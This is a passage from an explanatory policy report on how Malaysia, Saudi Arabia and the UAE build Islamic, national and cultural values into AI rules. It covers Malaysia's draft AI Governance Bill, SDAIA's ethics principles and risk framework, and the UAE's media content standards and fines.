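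A federal body would have trouble setting Islamic rules for AI nationwide. Malaysia's AI guidelines place AI under federal jurisdiction, but the constitution leaves Islamic law largely to the states. Each state has a mufti, a senior scholar who advises on religious questions. A fatwa, or religious ruling, becomes binding on Muslims in a state once the state publishes it in its official gazette. The federal Department of Islamic Development (JAKIM) coordinates policy but cannot bind the states by itself.

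The legal weight of Islamic guidance on AI therefore depends on its form as well as its content. A mufti's warning on a website not to rely on chatbots for religious rulings would be advice, but the same warning in a gazetted fatwa would bind Muslims in that state. It would not bind non-Muslims or Muslims in other states. The makers of a product such as NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot designed to follow Islamic teaching, would therefore have to track the legal position in every state. This is also a problem for makers of general chatbots, who usually do not know a user's religion and may not know which state the user is in.

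### A code of ethics without the Rukun Negara

Malaysia had also planned a national code of AI ethics. Asia Society traces the code to the AI roadmap, which officials drafted between December 2020 and March 2021. The roadmap allowed four years, until 2025, to develop the code. In March 2026 the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, still listed it among projects in development, according to Twentytwo13's *Gobind* (2026).

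The National AI Office, part of the digital ministry, has since published the code as the *Voluntary Artificial Intelligence (AI) Code Of Ethics (AICE)*. The office describes it as a bridge between the seven principles and the design and use of AI systems. Its description mentions neither the Rukun Negara nor religion, although it allows for further "national principles as they emerge". Like the guidelines, the code is not binding.

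The National AI Office's *Practical Guide* to the 2024 guidelines is vaguer about values than the guidelines themselves. In its introduction, the office writes that Malaysia must balance its ambition to become an AI hub with the need to protect "our core values", but does not list them. Officials seem to use the Rukun Negara less as they get closer to telling companies what to do. The audience may explain this, since a product manager needs to know how to test a data set and would gain little from a paragraph about national unity.

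Some people in the field would like more local content. The themes of a roundtable on AI governance in Malaysia included aligning global standards with local values and turning abstract principles into guidance for particular sectors (National University of Singapore [NUS], 2026). The 2024 guidelines were already supposed to align global standards with local values.

### The AI Governance Bill

On 10 July 2026 the National AI Office published a consultation paper on a binding law and gave the public three weeks to respond. Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), a Malaysian law firm, describes the aim as a shift from voluntary guidelines to accountability that the state can enforce.

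The bill would cover AI systems that companies sell or put into service in Malaysia, that anyone designs, develops or uses there, or that an organisation established there uses, wherever the servers are. Access Partnership's *Malaysia's proposed AI Governance Bill* (2026) notes that this could include foreign AI companies and cloud services. The bill would exempt personal use and systems used solely for defence or national security.

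The bill distinguishes developers, who shape what a system can do, from deployers, who put it to use. A company can be both. If a bank in Kuala Lumpur fine-tuned an American company's model and offered it to customers as an assistant, the American company would be a developer, and the bank would probably be a developer and a deployer.

A new Central AI Authority would maintain the risk framework, investigate incidents and help organisations comply. It could delegate powers to existing regulators, called sectoral leads, which could write codes of practice for their own sectors. CyberPeace's *Malaysia's First AI Law Is Coming* gives as examples the central bank, Bank Negara, for financial services and the Securities Commission for capital markets.

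Delegation might allow Islamic rules to apply to AI even if the bill never mentions Islam. Bank Negara already has a Shariah Advisory Council, whose rulings Islamic banks must follow. If the bank became the sectoral lead for finance, it could require an AI system that recommends Islamic mortgages to comply with those rulings. Few people would object, since customers choose Islamic finance because it follows Islamic law. Making JAKIM the lead for AI systems that discuss religion would be much more controversial, and neither Rahmat Lim & Partners nor CyberPeace suggests that anyone has proposed this.

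#### Five principles and "due regard"

Rahmat Lim & Partners and Baker McKenzie, another law firm, list the same five principles:

- human dignity
- transparency and explainability
- accountability
- safety and security
- data governance

Neither firm mentions God, Islam, the King or the Rukun Negara in its summary. The firms could have left out a passing reference in an introduction, but lawyers advising companies are unlikely to have missed a religious principle.

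The shorter list also no longer has separate principles for fairness and inclusiveness, the two that the 2024 guidelines had tied most closely to official values. The ministry had paired fairness with belief in God, and inclusiveness was the only principle whose definition referred to the Rukun Negara. Human dignity, which the ministry had matched with courtesy and morality, now comes first, but its content is secular. Under it, AI must not put important decisions entirely beyond human review, and organisations must not reduce people to data points.

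Developers and deployers would have to show "due regard" for the five principles. According to both firms, this means actively applying them in proportion to a system's nature, context and potential impact. That is a firmer duty than Indonesia's proposed requirement to "consider" social and cultural context, because a company could not comply just by writing a memo. Still, companies would have a lot of discretion. A hospital with a diagnostic tool would need a doctor to review the results, while a shop with a product recommender might need only a short notice that AI chose the products.

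The National AI Office asked respondents whether it should add further principles. A religious organisation or a ministry could have proposed the Rukun Negara in its response, and the office could still include it in the final bill.

#### Three tiers of risk

The bill defines risk as the possibility that an AI system causes death, bodily injury, unlawful deprivation of a fundamental liberty protected by the constitution, or "contravention of any written law". The list is a minimum, so the government could add to it.

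| Tier | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1: unacceptable | Someone develops or deploys the system with intent to cause harm | Ban |
| 2: high | No intent to cause harm, but a risk that harm will occur | Risk assessment, documentation, human oversight, monitoring and mitigation |
| 3: low | No foreseeable material harm | Due regard for the principles; lighter compliance |

Assessors would consider how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, how many people it would affect, how long it would last, and whether anyone could reverse it.

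### How "any written law" could bring religion back

Three of the four harms are fairly specific, but the fourth could cover anything that a legislature has banned. In Malaysian law, "written law" normally includes state enactments as well as acts of parliament, so the fourth harm would cover state and federal rules on religion and public morals unless the bill defined the term more narrowly.

The 2024 guidelines already hold that all laws in force apply to AI. Their list of relevant statutes includes the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which covers obscene and menacing material online. The list omits the Penal Code and all Islamic enactments, but the ministry notes that it is not exhaustive. The Star's *AI Governance Bill imminent* (2025) reported that Gobind has also presented the bill as a way to curb harmful online content.

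The bill would add a duty to act earlier. Under ordinary content law, the authorities usually step in after someone has published something illegal. The bill would make a company consider before release whether its system might produce such material. If so, the system could fall into the high-risk tier, and the company would have to assess, document and reduce the risk. The Central AI Authority could issue directions after an incident, which could include a near miss, even if prosecutors never charged anyone.

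Since 1988, a law in Selangor, Malaysia's most populous state, has restricted the use of listed words, including "Allah", in connection with religions other than Islam. Malay-language Bibles use "Allah" for God, so a chatbot that explains the Gospel of John in Malay might use a restricted word in its first sentence. On a literal reading of the bill, the developer would have to treat this as a risk of harm and perhaps add a filter. The filter would give Christians a worse service than Muslims, the kind of religious bias that the 2024 guidelines associate with a failure to respect belief in God.

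A church that built its own Bible study assistant could even see it banned, because the church would be using the word deliberately, and intent to cause a listed harm puts a system in the banned tier. The drafters surely did not have this in mind. The church could argue that a ban would itself deprive its members of a fundamental liberty, which is also a listed harm. But the constitution allows laws that restrict the spreading of other religions among Muslims, so the outcome might depend on who could use the assistant.

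The fourth harm may be narrower than it looks, for three reasons. First, some offences require intent. The Penal Code punishes people who deliberately wound the religious feelings of others, and since a chatbot has no intentions, prosecutors would have to prove those of a person behind it. Second, Islamic criminal law applies only to Muslims, in courts separate from the civil ones, and a company cannot profess a religion. Third, any general chatbot could break some law on some occasion. If a remote possibility were enough, the authority would have to classify nearly all of them as high-risk, which would make the tiers useless. The lowest tier's reference to "foreseeable material" harm suggests that the drafters want to exclude trivial risks.

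In January 2026 a deputy minister told parliament that existing laws would deal with the negative effects of AI, depending on the context, while the new act would strengthen the governance of AI systems (Malay Mail (2026)). Under this division, the police and the communications regulator would continue to handle insults to religion, and the Central AI Authority would concentrate on testing and documentation. But the wording in the consultation paper does not guarantee this. If the government wants that division, it could limit the fourth harm to a list of named statutes.

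### Anwar's contrast with the West

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has suggested that the bill will be distinctively Malaysian. On 24 February 2026, he said that in the national context, citizens' rights and "moral and ethical considerations" would get special attention in discussions of AI risks, harms and incident reporting. He said this approach "may differ from Western practices", which he said tend to be more technical (The Sun Daily's *AI Governance Bill to prioritise ethics, accountability* (2026)). He did not mention Islam or the Rukun Negara in that passage.

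The consultation paper, published less than five months later, covers all three subjects he named. It clearly covers citizens' rights, since one of its four harms is the loss of a fundamental liberty. Its coverage of morality is less clear, because none of the harms is a moral offence as such, and an incident is an event that causes or could cause AI harm. For example, a chatbot that encouraged adultery would cause a listed harm only if it broke a written law or led to one of the other three harms.

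The contrast with the West is also weaker than it sounds. The 2024 guidelines summarise the European Union's AI Act, which classes systems that threaten safety or fundamental rights as high-risk. Malaysia's three tiers and concern for liberty are close to this approach. If anything, the proposals differ most from the EU's in their reference to any written law, a legal test that is only indirectly moral.

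Other ministers have used similar language to make points that would be familiar to EU policymakers. In January, Malay Mail reported the values as justice, security, human dignity and the rule of law, all as part of protecting human rights. In June, Gobind told parliament that AI has no legal personality or moral responsibility, so the people and organisations behind it must answer for any harm (Bernama, *AI Governance Bill To Ensure Human, Organisational Accountability*, 2026). His argument about blame is moral in a sense, but it has no particular connection to Malaysian values.

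Civil society groups have also based their arguments on human rights. The Sinar Project (2025), a Malaysian group, wants AI governance to reflect international standards, including those on free expression in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Malaysia has not ratified that treaty, but it has joined the UN convention on discrimination against women, which the group also cites.

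### Not yet in parliament

The bill has missed several target dates. In November 2025 Gobind said drafting was in its final phase, according to The Star. When the consultation opened in July 2026, Rahmat Lim & Partners expected the government to table the bill before the end of the year. On 10 September Gobind gave the first quarter of 2027 as the latest date (The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026)). By 5 October he expected to table it early in the new year (The Star's *Gobind* (2026)).

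On 24 November he was still telling parliament what the bill would do. Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026) quotes him on a system for reporting AI incidents and on the danger that children will become emotionally dependent on chatbots. He planned to work with the health ministry on mental health and with the women's and family ministry on social protection. By early December there were no reports that the bill had been tabled, so Malaysia, like Indonesia, had no binding AI law.

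The government has meanwhile set up AI Malaysia Berhad, a permanent corporation under the digital ministry that builds on the work of the National AI Office, according to GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute*. An AI safety institute within the corporation will test systems and develop standards.

Those standards may have to settle at least one question about values, namely what content is harmful to children. In October the ministry said the bill would require developers of children's chatbots to assess risks regularly and filter out harmful content (The Star's *Children's AI chatbots must be safe by design, says ministry* (2026)). Most parents would agree on a filter for instructions on self-harm, but they would be less likely to agree on how a chatbot should answer a Muslim teenager who asks whether it is possible to leave Islam. A developer would need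 to know whether the ministry considers an honest answer harmful.

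## How does Saudi Arabia base AI principles on Islamic values?

Saudi Arabia has two main sets of AI principles, and only the later one refers to Islam by name. Under the 2023 ethics principles, developers should respect the Kingdom's "cultural values", but the document does not list them. The 2026 risk management framework presents its general principles as Islamic values, such as justice and doing no harm, yet the tasks it gives companies are similar to those a secular country might set. Both documents are soft law. A third text, which would require companies to register, was still a draft in September 2026.

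The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) wrote all three. It regulates AI and has also built AI systems, including ALLaM, the Arabic language model behind the chatbot Humain Chat. A 2019 cabinet resolution allows it to set policies and standards for data and AI, send them to public and private bodies, and follow up on compliance.

### The seven ethics principles

SDAIA released a draft of the principles for consultation in September 2022, during the Global AI Summit in Riyadh (Saudi Gazette, *Saudi Arabia announces AI Ethics Principles for public consultation*, 2022). It published the final text a year later.

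Sources disagree on the version number of SDAIA's AI ethics principles. The Arabic edition, *مبادئ أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2023), has "first version" on its cover. Meenagh, Koroleva and Tucker (2024), lawyers at Latham & Watkins, also call it version 1.0 in *Artificial Intelligence Law*, but a Baker McKenzie client note is titled *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0*. The note describes the September 2023 publication and lists the same seven principles, so "2.0" may come from counting the consultation draft as the first version.

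The principles are fairness; privacy and security; humanity; social and environmental benefits; reliability and safety; transparency and explainability; and accountability and responsibility. They apply to anyone in the Kingdom who develops or adopts AI, including individuals. SDAIA sorts systems into four levels of risk. It places no restrictions on systems at the lowest level, such as spam filters, and does not allow those at the highest, such as systems that exploit children or rank people socially.

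The words "Islam" and "sharia" do not appear in the Arabic edition of Saudi Arabia's AI principles. The introduction starts from the Kingdom's commitment to human rights and "its cultural values", and then cites international standards. Religion appears only in two protections. Developers should not restrict a system's functions to particular groups defined by religion, sex, race or age, and they should normally keep sensitive data, including religious belief, out of a model's inputs. Indonesia's draft ethics regulation omits religion from its equivalent category of sensitive data, so the Saudi text protects religious minorities more on this point.

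The rule has an exception for systems that cannot work without sensitive data, if the developer gives reasons. Saudi agencies would need this exception. For example, only Muslims may enter Mecca, so software that checks permits for the city has to take religion into account.

### What "cultural values" means for a developer

Official values enter mainly through the third principle, humanity. In Baker McKenzie's English wording, developers should build AI systems with an ethical method "based on intrinsic and fundamental human rights and cultural values". SDAIA then sets tasks for each stage of a system's life:

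| Stage | Task involving cultural values |
|---|---|
| Planning and design | Decide how the system will align with human rights and the Kingdom's cultural and social values; choose and test techniques for this |
| Data preparation | Obtain, classify and process data in a way that respects those values |
| Building and testing | Make sure automated decisions take those values into account |
| Deployment | Check periodically that results do not conflict with those values; correct harmful results |

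The checklist at the end of the document has a matching question for each of the four stages. It marks all four questions as "binding on any third party", but marks the question on whether the team has reviewed the diversity of its data as not binding. SDAIA apparently expects organisations to hold outsiders, such as suppliers, to Saudi cultural values more firmly than to data diversity.

The document defines terms as basic as "data" but doesn't define "cultural values". If an advertising agency in Jeddah asked an image generator for a picture of a couple drinking wine at dinner, the developer might refuse the request because alcohol is contrary to Islamic law. But the checklist doesn't cover this case or less obvious ones, such as a couple holding hands. The developer would have to infer the values from other laws or from what local media publish.

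In its AI ethics principles, SDAIA nearly always mentions cultural values together with human rights, and it does not rank them. The two could conflict if, for instance, a user asked a company's chatbot for arguments in favour of leaving Islam. A Saudi official would probably put the religious value first, because the Basic Law ranks it above human rights.

SDAIA's guide for executives, *أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2024), uses the OECD's five AI principles instead of SDAIA's own seven. The five are inclusive growth, human values and justice, transparency, robustness and security, and accountability, none of which is specifically Saudi.

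### Islamic values in the 2026 risk framework

Saudi Arabia's National Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework mentions Islam explicitly. The law firm Gowling WLG dates its publication to April 2026, while a database of technology rules gives 14 July as the date of adoption (Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority adopted National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The framework applies to government and private organisations in every sector. It provides a method for managing risk but doesn't set technical standards.

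According to Gowling WLG, the framework's general principles rest on Islamic values, including justice, transparency, protecting rights, human dignity and doing no harm, and the seven ethics principles build on these foundations. But SDAIA had published the same seven principles in 2023 without mentioning Islam, so the Islamic values are more likely a justification for an existing list than its source. Malaysia's science ministry similarly matched the Rukun Negara to principles from an earlier roadmap.

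The religious basis also received little publicity. The Saudi newspaper Okaz covered the launch and named all seven principles but did not mention Islamic values. Neither did the English-language report, Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Introduces National Framework for Managing AI Risks*.

#### From values to tasks

The framework has five phases. An organisation describes its system and the system's permitted uses, identifies the risks, scores them, decides how to treat each one, and keeps monitoring after launch. The table pairs the five values with these phases, but only approximately, because the framework connects the values to the principles as a group.

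| Islamic value | Closest ethics principle | Task for the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Fairness | Look for bias and unequal performance across groups; monitor fairness after launch |
| Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Map how data flows; plan how to tell users about changes |
| Protecting rights | Privacy and security; accountability | Sort data by sensitivity; treat loss of basic rights as a catastrophic impact |
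| Human dignity | Humanity | None of its own |
| Doing no harm | Reliability and safety; social and environmental benefits | Score every risk, then avoid, reduce, transfer or accept it |

Human dignity is the value with the least effect. The task closest to it is deciding where a person must check the system's work, but that has more to do with control. If a customer service bot mocked a user's stammer, the company would probably record the problem under bias or harm rather than dignity.

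The other four values do lead to real work, but none of it requires any knowledge of Islam. The same is true of the seven categories of risk in Gowling WLG's summary:

- bias, discrimination and harm
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- harmful use
- human-machine interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental impacts
- safety and limitations

The framework's risk categories correspond almost one for one to those of the AI Risk Repository, a database that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere released in 2024. Like the repository, the framework also classifies each risk by whether a person or the system caused it, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after launch.

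Okaz gives a different list, which largely restates the ethics principles as risks, such as "transparency and explainability risks". SDAIA may have changed the categories between April and July, or the newspaper may have simplified them. Neither list has a category for offending religion or breaking Islamic law. If a chatbot invented a saying of the Prophet, the company would presumably file it under misinformation or reliability, as it would any other factual error.

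#### How the framework measures harm

"Doing no harm" recalls a well-known saying of the Prophet, usually translated as "no harm and no reciprocating harm", which Muslim jurists treat as a general legal maxim. In the framework it becomes a multiplication:

Risk level = likelihood × impact

Likelihood and impact each have four levels, which gives scores from 1 to 16. Likelihood runs from "rare" (less than a 1 percent chance a year) to "near-certain" (50 percent or more), and impact runs from low to catastrophic. Scores of 1–2 are low, 3–6 medium, 8–12 high and 16 catastrophic.

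Suppose a hospital's AI system has just under a 1 percent chance each year of leaking thousands of patient records. The impact is catastrophic but the likelihood is rare, so the risk scores 1 × 4 = 4, which is medium. A system likely to make trivial errors scores 3 × 1 = 3, which is also medium. The hospital could accept its risk if the risk fell within its agreed limits and it had a plan to review it.

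This doesn't necessarily conflict with Islamic law, since jurists have long accepted a smaller harm to prevent a larger one. But a risk manager in another country could use the same grid without knowing that maxim.

In the framework's own example, a government agency uses a language model to help staff draft memos and meeting summaries. The model receives only non-sensitive information, and a person reviews all of its output. SDAIA still identifies eight risks and rates them all medium. The example mostly shows how much paperwork a careful organisation would do for a simple writing tool.

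### The Riyadh Charter

SDAIA has also promoted, outside Saudi Arabia, Islamic principles for AI. In September 2024, it launched the Riyadh Charter on AI for the Islamic World with the Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO). Fifty-three of ICESCO's member countries have approved the charter.

In a statement quoted in Gulf Times' *ISESCO announces launch of Riyadh Charter on ethics of artificial intelligence*, ICESCO describes the charter's aim as a comprehensive framework for developing AI in line with the ethical values and principles of the Islamic world. The statement also mentions sustainable development and international cooperation. The charter's stated purpose therefore includes religious identity, which the 2023 ethics principles never mention.

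At a session of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists who advise on Islamic law, the council heard the charter described as a moral compass for AI that makes up for other international charters' failure to fully reflect Islamic values. SDAIA seems less inclined to contrast the charter with international ones. Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Supports Saudi Arabia’s Leadership in Shaping Global AI Ethics* presents the charter as a result of work that also follows UNESCO's recommendations.

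The charter appears to be soft law. A government's approval does not by itself bind companies, and neither ICESCO nor the jurists can fine a developer. Enforcing one reading of Islamic values across ICESCO's member states would also be difficult. Malaysia and Saudi Arabia are both members but give Islamic law different constitutional weight, so a Saudi judge might object to a chatbot that a Malaysian judge would accept.

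### What binds a developer

Organisations mostly assess themselves under the ethics principles. They are supposed to appoint people to four roles: the head of the organisation or its data chief, a compliance officer, an AI officer and an assessor who audits systems. They can then work through the checklist and, if they wish, register with SDAIA, which measures registered organisations' compliance.

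SDAIA can reward a product or an organisation with a "motivational tag" (a "badge" in English-language sources) that reflects how mature its practices are. According to the Arabic edition, a separate guide will explain the categories and how to earn the tags. A tag might help a company win customers, but the principles include no penalty for lacking one.

Under the principles, the organisation responsible for a system built by an outside company should also make sure, before buying or adopting it, that the supplier has paid attention to AI ethics and that all the documentation is available. There is no pass mark, and no rule excludes a supplier who fails. But a ministry could copy the checklist into a contract, which would oblige the supplier to assess cultural values even though no law requires it.

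Government bodies have further guidance on their own use of generative AI. According to *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, an undated guide by another law firm, CMS, this guidance bans using restricted data and requires human review of all outputs. These conditions would affect what an agency buys, but they concern security and accuracy more than religion.

Penalties come from other laws, such as the Personal Data Protection Law, which allows companies to be fined up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million). The fine may double for a repeat offence. Disclosing sensitive data, including someone's religious beliefs, with intent to harm that person or for personal gain can lead to two years in prison.

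The Anti-Cyber Crime Law of 2007 is the more important statute for religious content. Under Article 6, producing or transmitting online material that harms public order, religious values or public morals carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to 3 million riyals. Someone who used a chatbot to write a verse mocking the Prophet and posted it could face charges. Saudi Arabia therefore protects religious values much more strongly through content law than through its AI principles.

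#### Why lawyers disagree

Meenagh and colleagues conclude that the ethics principles are not legally binding. The text sets no specific penalties, and they know of no power for SDAIA to enforce the principles as such. As of January 2024, they had found no AI-specific enforcement in Saudi Arabia. CMS also considers SDAIA's AI guidance in general to be non-binding, unless an instrument is linked to an enforceable law.

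Another firm, Morrison Foerster, makes the principles sound stricter. It calls SDAIA a "regulatory, supervisory, and enforcement authority" under the principles and refers to a "requirement" to nominate people for the ethics roles.

Both sides can find support in the wording. The principles define an adopting entity as one that must comply with them, and the controls use "must" throughout. According to Meenagh and colleagues' account of the English edition, SDAIA may also carry out investigations and audits. Those powers make SDAIA look like an enforcer, even if it cannot issue fines.

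The Arabic edition is milder than the English one. It lists SDAIA's tasks as updating the principles, planning their adoption, giving advice, coordinating with other agencies, and measuring compliance through optional registration. It does not list investigations. The accountability principle in the English edition makes developers "ethically responsible and liable" for harmful decisions, but the Arabic mentions only moral responsibility. Arabic is the official language under the Basic Law, so the Arabic edition would probably carry more weight in a dispute.

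The principles are therefore probably non-binding. SDAIA can follow up on compliance, but it would need another law to punish anyone. The principles could still matter to a company with a careless record, because a regulator investigating a data leak might ask whether the company had followed the ethics checklist. Gowling WLG expects the accountability principles in the newer risk framework to influence future decisions on enforcement and liability in a similar way.

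### The draft Responsible AI Policy

Registration under the ethics principles is optional, but on 3 April 2026 SDAIA opened a one-month consultation on a Responsible AI Policy that would require private companies to register if they develop, operate or deploy AI products. They would receive a certificate and have to renew it every year. The duty would apply first to large companies and those in high-risk sectors, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

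*Saudi Arabia moves to operationalise responsible AI governance* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Access Partnership, lists four tiers of risk, from low to critical, and audits for high-risk systems. Ethics labels would show how well a company complies, much like the existing tags. Developers would also have to watermark all AI outputs and use varied data sources to reduce bias (Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation on draft Responsible AI* (2026)). Watermarking all outputs would be difficult because a watermark in a short text answer is easily lost when someone rewrites it.

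None of these summaries mentions Islamic values. Those values would most likely enter the policy through content moderation, which Access Partnership includes among the draft's requirements. A company that has to moderate a chatbot's answers needs to know which ones are unacceptable, and existing Saudi content law already defines some of them. If the final policy referred to that law, a developer could have to filter out insults to religion to comply with an AI rule as well as to avoid prosecution.

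In September 2026, the OECD policy database's entry *Responsible AI Policy* (2026) classed the policy as binding but still "proposed or under development". The entry also mentions early results, such as greater awareness of AI governance, which is surprising for a policy not yet in force. It describes supporting regulations and compliance mechanisms as expected to follow. These would have to set out what happens to a company that does not register.

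## How do the UAE, Qatar and the other Gulf states protect religious and national values?

The UAE protects religious values through its media law, which sets fines of up to 1 million dirhams (about $272,000) for disrespecting God or a faith. The law does not mention AI, but regulators have warned twice that its standards cover AI-generated images. The UAE's AI charter does not mention religion. Qatar and Bahrain refer to local or Islamic values in their AI guidance, though this guidance is apparently not legally binding.

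### The UAE's charter and its media standards

*The UAE Charter for the Development & Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has twelve general principles of a few sentences each. Most, such as safety, data privacy and transparency, would suit any country. The government calls its charter a "guiding framework", and the document contains no penalties or complaints procedure, so it is soft law.

Official values could enter through the sixth principle, which calls for human oversight of AI in line with "ethical values and social standards", and the twelfth, which stresses compliance with international treaties and local laws.

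The charter does not specify whose social standards count, which matters in a country where most residents are foreigners. Since 2020, for example, unmarried couples have been able to live together legally in the UAE, but many residents still disapprove. A company whose chatbot helps people find flats could use the charter to justify treating such a couple like any other customers, because the law allows it, or being more cautious because of local opinion.

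Other government documents add little. The UAE government's web page on the charter, dated June 2026, lists balancing technology with "social values" among the objectives. The government's *UAE Position on AI Policy* (2024), which extends the charter to foreign policy, promises to uphold tolerance and reject "fanatical ideology, hate speech, racism and sectarianism". The aim seems to be peace between people of different faiths rather than the defence of Islam. The paper also calls for "checkpoints within AI tools" that would let governments ensure compliance with ethical standards. It does not describe these checkpoints, but governments could presumably use them to enforce religious standards too.

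The UAE's media content standards are binding under Article 17 of *Federal Decree by Law No. (55) of 2023 Concerning Media Regulation*, which took effect on 1 December 2023.

| | AI charter | Media content standards |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | No mention | Respect God, Islamic beliefs, monotheistic religions and other beliefs |
| The state | No duty of respect | Respect the system of government, its symbols, institutions and policies |
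| Society | Oversee AI in line with "ethical values and social standards" | Respect heritage and national identity; do not offend "prevailing values" |
| Who should follow it | Anyone who develops or uses AI | Everyone who practises a media activity |
| Penalties | None | Warnings, fines, closure, loss of licence |

Article 17 has fifteen specific standards, and the UAE's *Cabinet Resolution No. (68) of 2024* adds five more. One of the five requires advertisements to respect the country's culture, identity and values. This would apply to advertisements that a company makes with AI.

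The religious standard names only Islam, but the phrase "other beliefs" gives Hindus and Buddhists the same protection. On paper, an AI-generated video that mocks Ganesha breaks the same rule as one that mocks the Prophet, with the same range of fines. It is less clear whether atheism counts as a belief.

Religions also contradict each other. A Christian video about the crucifixion contradicts what most Muslims believe, since the Quran is usually read as teaching that Jesus did not die on the cross. The standard forbids disrespect and offence, not disagreement, but it does not explain how to tell them apart, so a company that wanted its chatbot to comply would have to decide for itself.

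### Who has to obey the media standards?

Article 17 applies to everyone who practises "an activity or profession in the field of media". Article 8 defines media activities as almost any production or distribution of content for the public, paid or unpaid, so Article 17 covers more than journalists and broadcasters. The National's *UAE social media laws* (2026), a guide to what people may post, presents the standards as rules for social media users and puts respect for religion first. The standards also apply in media free zones, the special economic areas where many foreign media companies have offices.

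AI does not appear in the law or in the Cabinet's 2024 regulation. But the definition of media outlets includes "any modern or future technology that may be integrated into the media sector", and the definition of media content does not require a human author. If someone posts an AI-generated picture, the standards apply to it as they would to a photograph.

A business is similarly responsible for AI output it publishes. Under Article 12, the party responsible for a digital media activity answers for whatever it publishes, with or without a permit. If a Dubai travel agency used a language model to write its blog and the model made a joke about pilgrims, the agency could not avoid responsibility by blaming the model.

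The law does not settle whether its standards cover private chats with a chatbot. It excludes material that has "the characteristic of private correspondence". A chatbot's answer resembles a private letter in that only one person sees it, but anyone can use the service, and correspondence normally involves two people. If the user posts a screenshot of the answer, the user has published it and the standards clearly apply.

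The standards are least likely to apply to a developer that only supplies a model to other businesses, because it publishes nothing itself. *A game-enhancer, not a game-changer*, a note by the law firm Bird & Bird, lists traditional broadcasters, social media platforms, individuals and gaming companies as examples of who needs a media licence, but does not include AI developers. A developer that also ran a public news app with AI summaries would be much closer to an ordinary media company.

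Article 32 of the Cabinet's regulation allows the regulator to ask its foreign counterpart to act against an unlicensed foreign outlet, to start legal proceedings, or to work with other authorities to block the outlet. The article refers to broadcasts and signals, so the drafters were probably thinking of satellite television. But websites and electronic platforms are also media outlets under the law, and the regulator could argue that a foreign chatbot counts as one too. Blocking would then matter more than a fine, because a company with no office in the UAE might not pay.

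### What the fines are

The UAE's *Cabinet Resolution No. (42) of 2025* sets fines at four levels of severity. The table gives the lowest and highest fines for selected violations.

| Violation | Lowest fine (dirhams) | Highest fine (dirhams) |
|---|---|---|
| Disrespecting God, Islamic beliefs or any other belief | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Provoking sectarian strife; inciting hatred, violence or terrorism | 100,000 | 500,000 |
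| Disrespecting the system of government, its symbols or institutions | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Disrespecting the state's domestic or foreign policies | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Disrespecting heritage and national identity | 25,000 | 150,000 |
| Undermining the prevailing values of society | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Publishing false news or forged documents | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The highest maximum fine is for offences against religion. It is twice the maximum for insulting the state or inciting terrorism. These are only administrative fines, and Article 23 of the media law leaves room for penalties under other laws, so someone who incited violence could also face a criminal court.

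The fine doubles if the offender repeats the violation within a year, up to 2 million dirhams. The regulator can also close a business for up to six months and renew the closure.

A committee of three to seven media specialists decides on violations of the content standards. The resolution does not require any of them to be a religious scholar, although they may have to decide whether a video insults a religion. It also does not define the four levels of severity. The committee considers the media, economic, political and social impact of the content, so the size of the audience probably matters, and an offensive AI cartoon might lead to a smaller fine if few people saw it.

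Offenders have 15 days to file a grievance with the body that penalised them. If it does not decide within another 15 days, the grievance fails automatically, which favours the regulator.

Since 1 January 2026, that regulator has been the National Media Authority, which replaced the UAE Media Council. Under the UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law No. (11) of 2025* (2025), it sets content standards in coordination with other authorities and monitors what people publish. It also took over the official news agency, WAM, and must help enhance the country's "positive image". That task may make it a less neutral judge of whether a post disrespects the state. The conflict seems less serious for religion, though concern for the country's image abroad also gives the regulator some reason to protect foreign residents' faiths.

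The authority uses the standards against individuals. In August 2026 it took legal action against two people over a livestream it considered contrary to national identity and cultural values, and an advertising permit was suspended for three months as a result, according to Ata (2026), in *Advertiser permit suspended for three months over offensive online content*. For a person who earns a living from sponsored posts, the suspension could cost more than a small fine.

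### AI images of leaders and national symbols

The regulators' clearest statements on AI concern the state rather than religion. In September 2025 the UAE Media Council announced that using AI to depict national symbols or public figures without prior official approval was a "clear legal violation" of the content standards. It also treated using AI to attack "societal values and principles" as a media offence that could lead to fines, the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad reported.

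The National Media Authority repeated the rule about symbols and public figures a year later in a post on X. *Using AI to create images of public figures?* (Ata, 2026) reports that the authority based the rule on existing standards, which require respect for the system of government, national symbols and national identity and prohibit false or misleading material.

The rule goes further than the wording of those standards. Article 17 requires respect for rulers, not permission to depict them. A flattering portrait is presumably respectful, and if it is clearly labelled as AI-generated, it is hard to call misleading. Yet the regulator would treat it as a violation without official approval. The approval requirement is therefore an interpretation of the law, and someone who read only Article 17 would not know about it.

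Neither report defines "public figure". The term clearly covers ministers and members of the ruling families, but it could also cover a footballer or a television chef. If it did, a fan would need official approval to make an AI picture of a goalkeeper with a trophy.

The 2025 statement called on social media users, media institutions and content creators to comply. It included no instruction for developers of image generators to refuse requests. A developer could still block pictures of Emirati rulers to keep customers from breaking the rule unknowingly, but the legal risk falls mainly on the customers.

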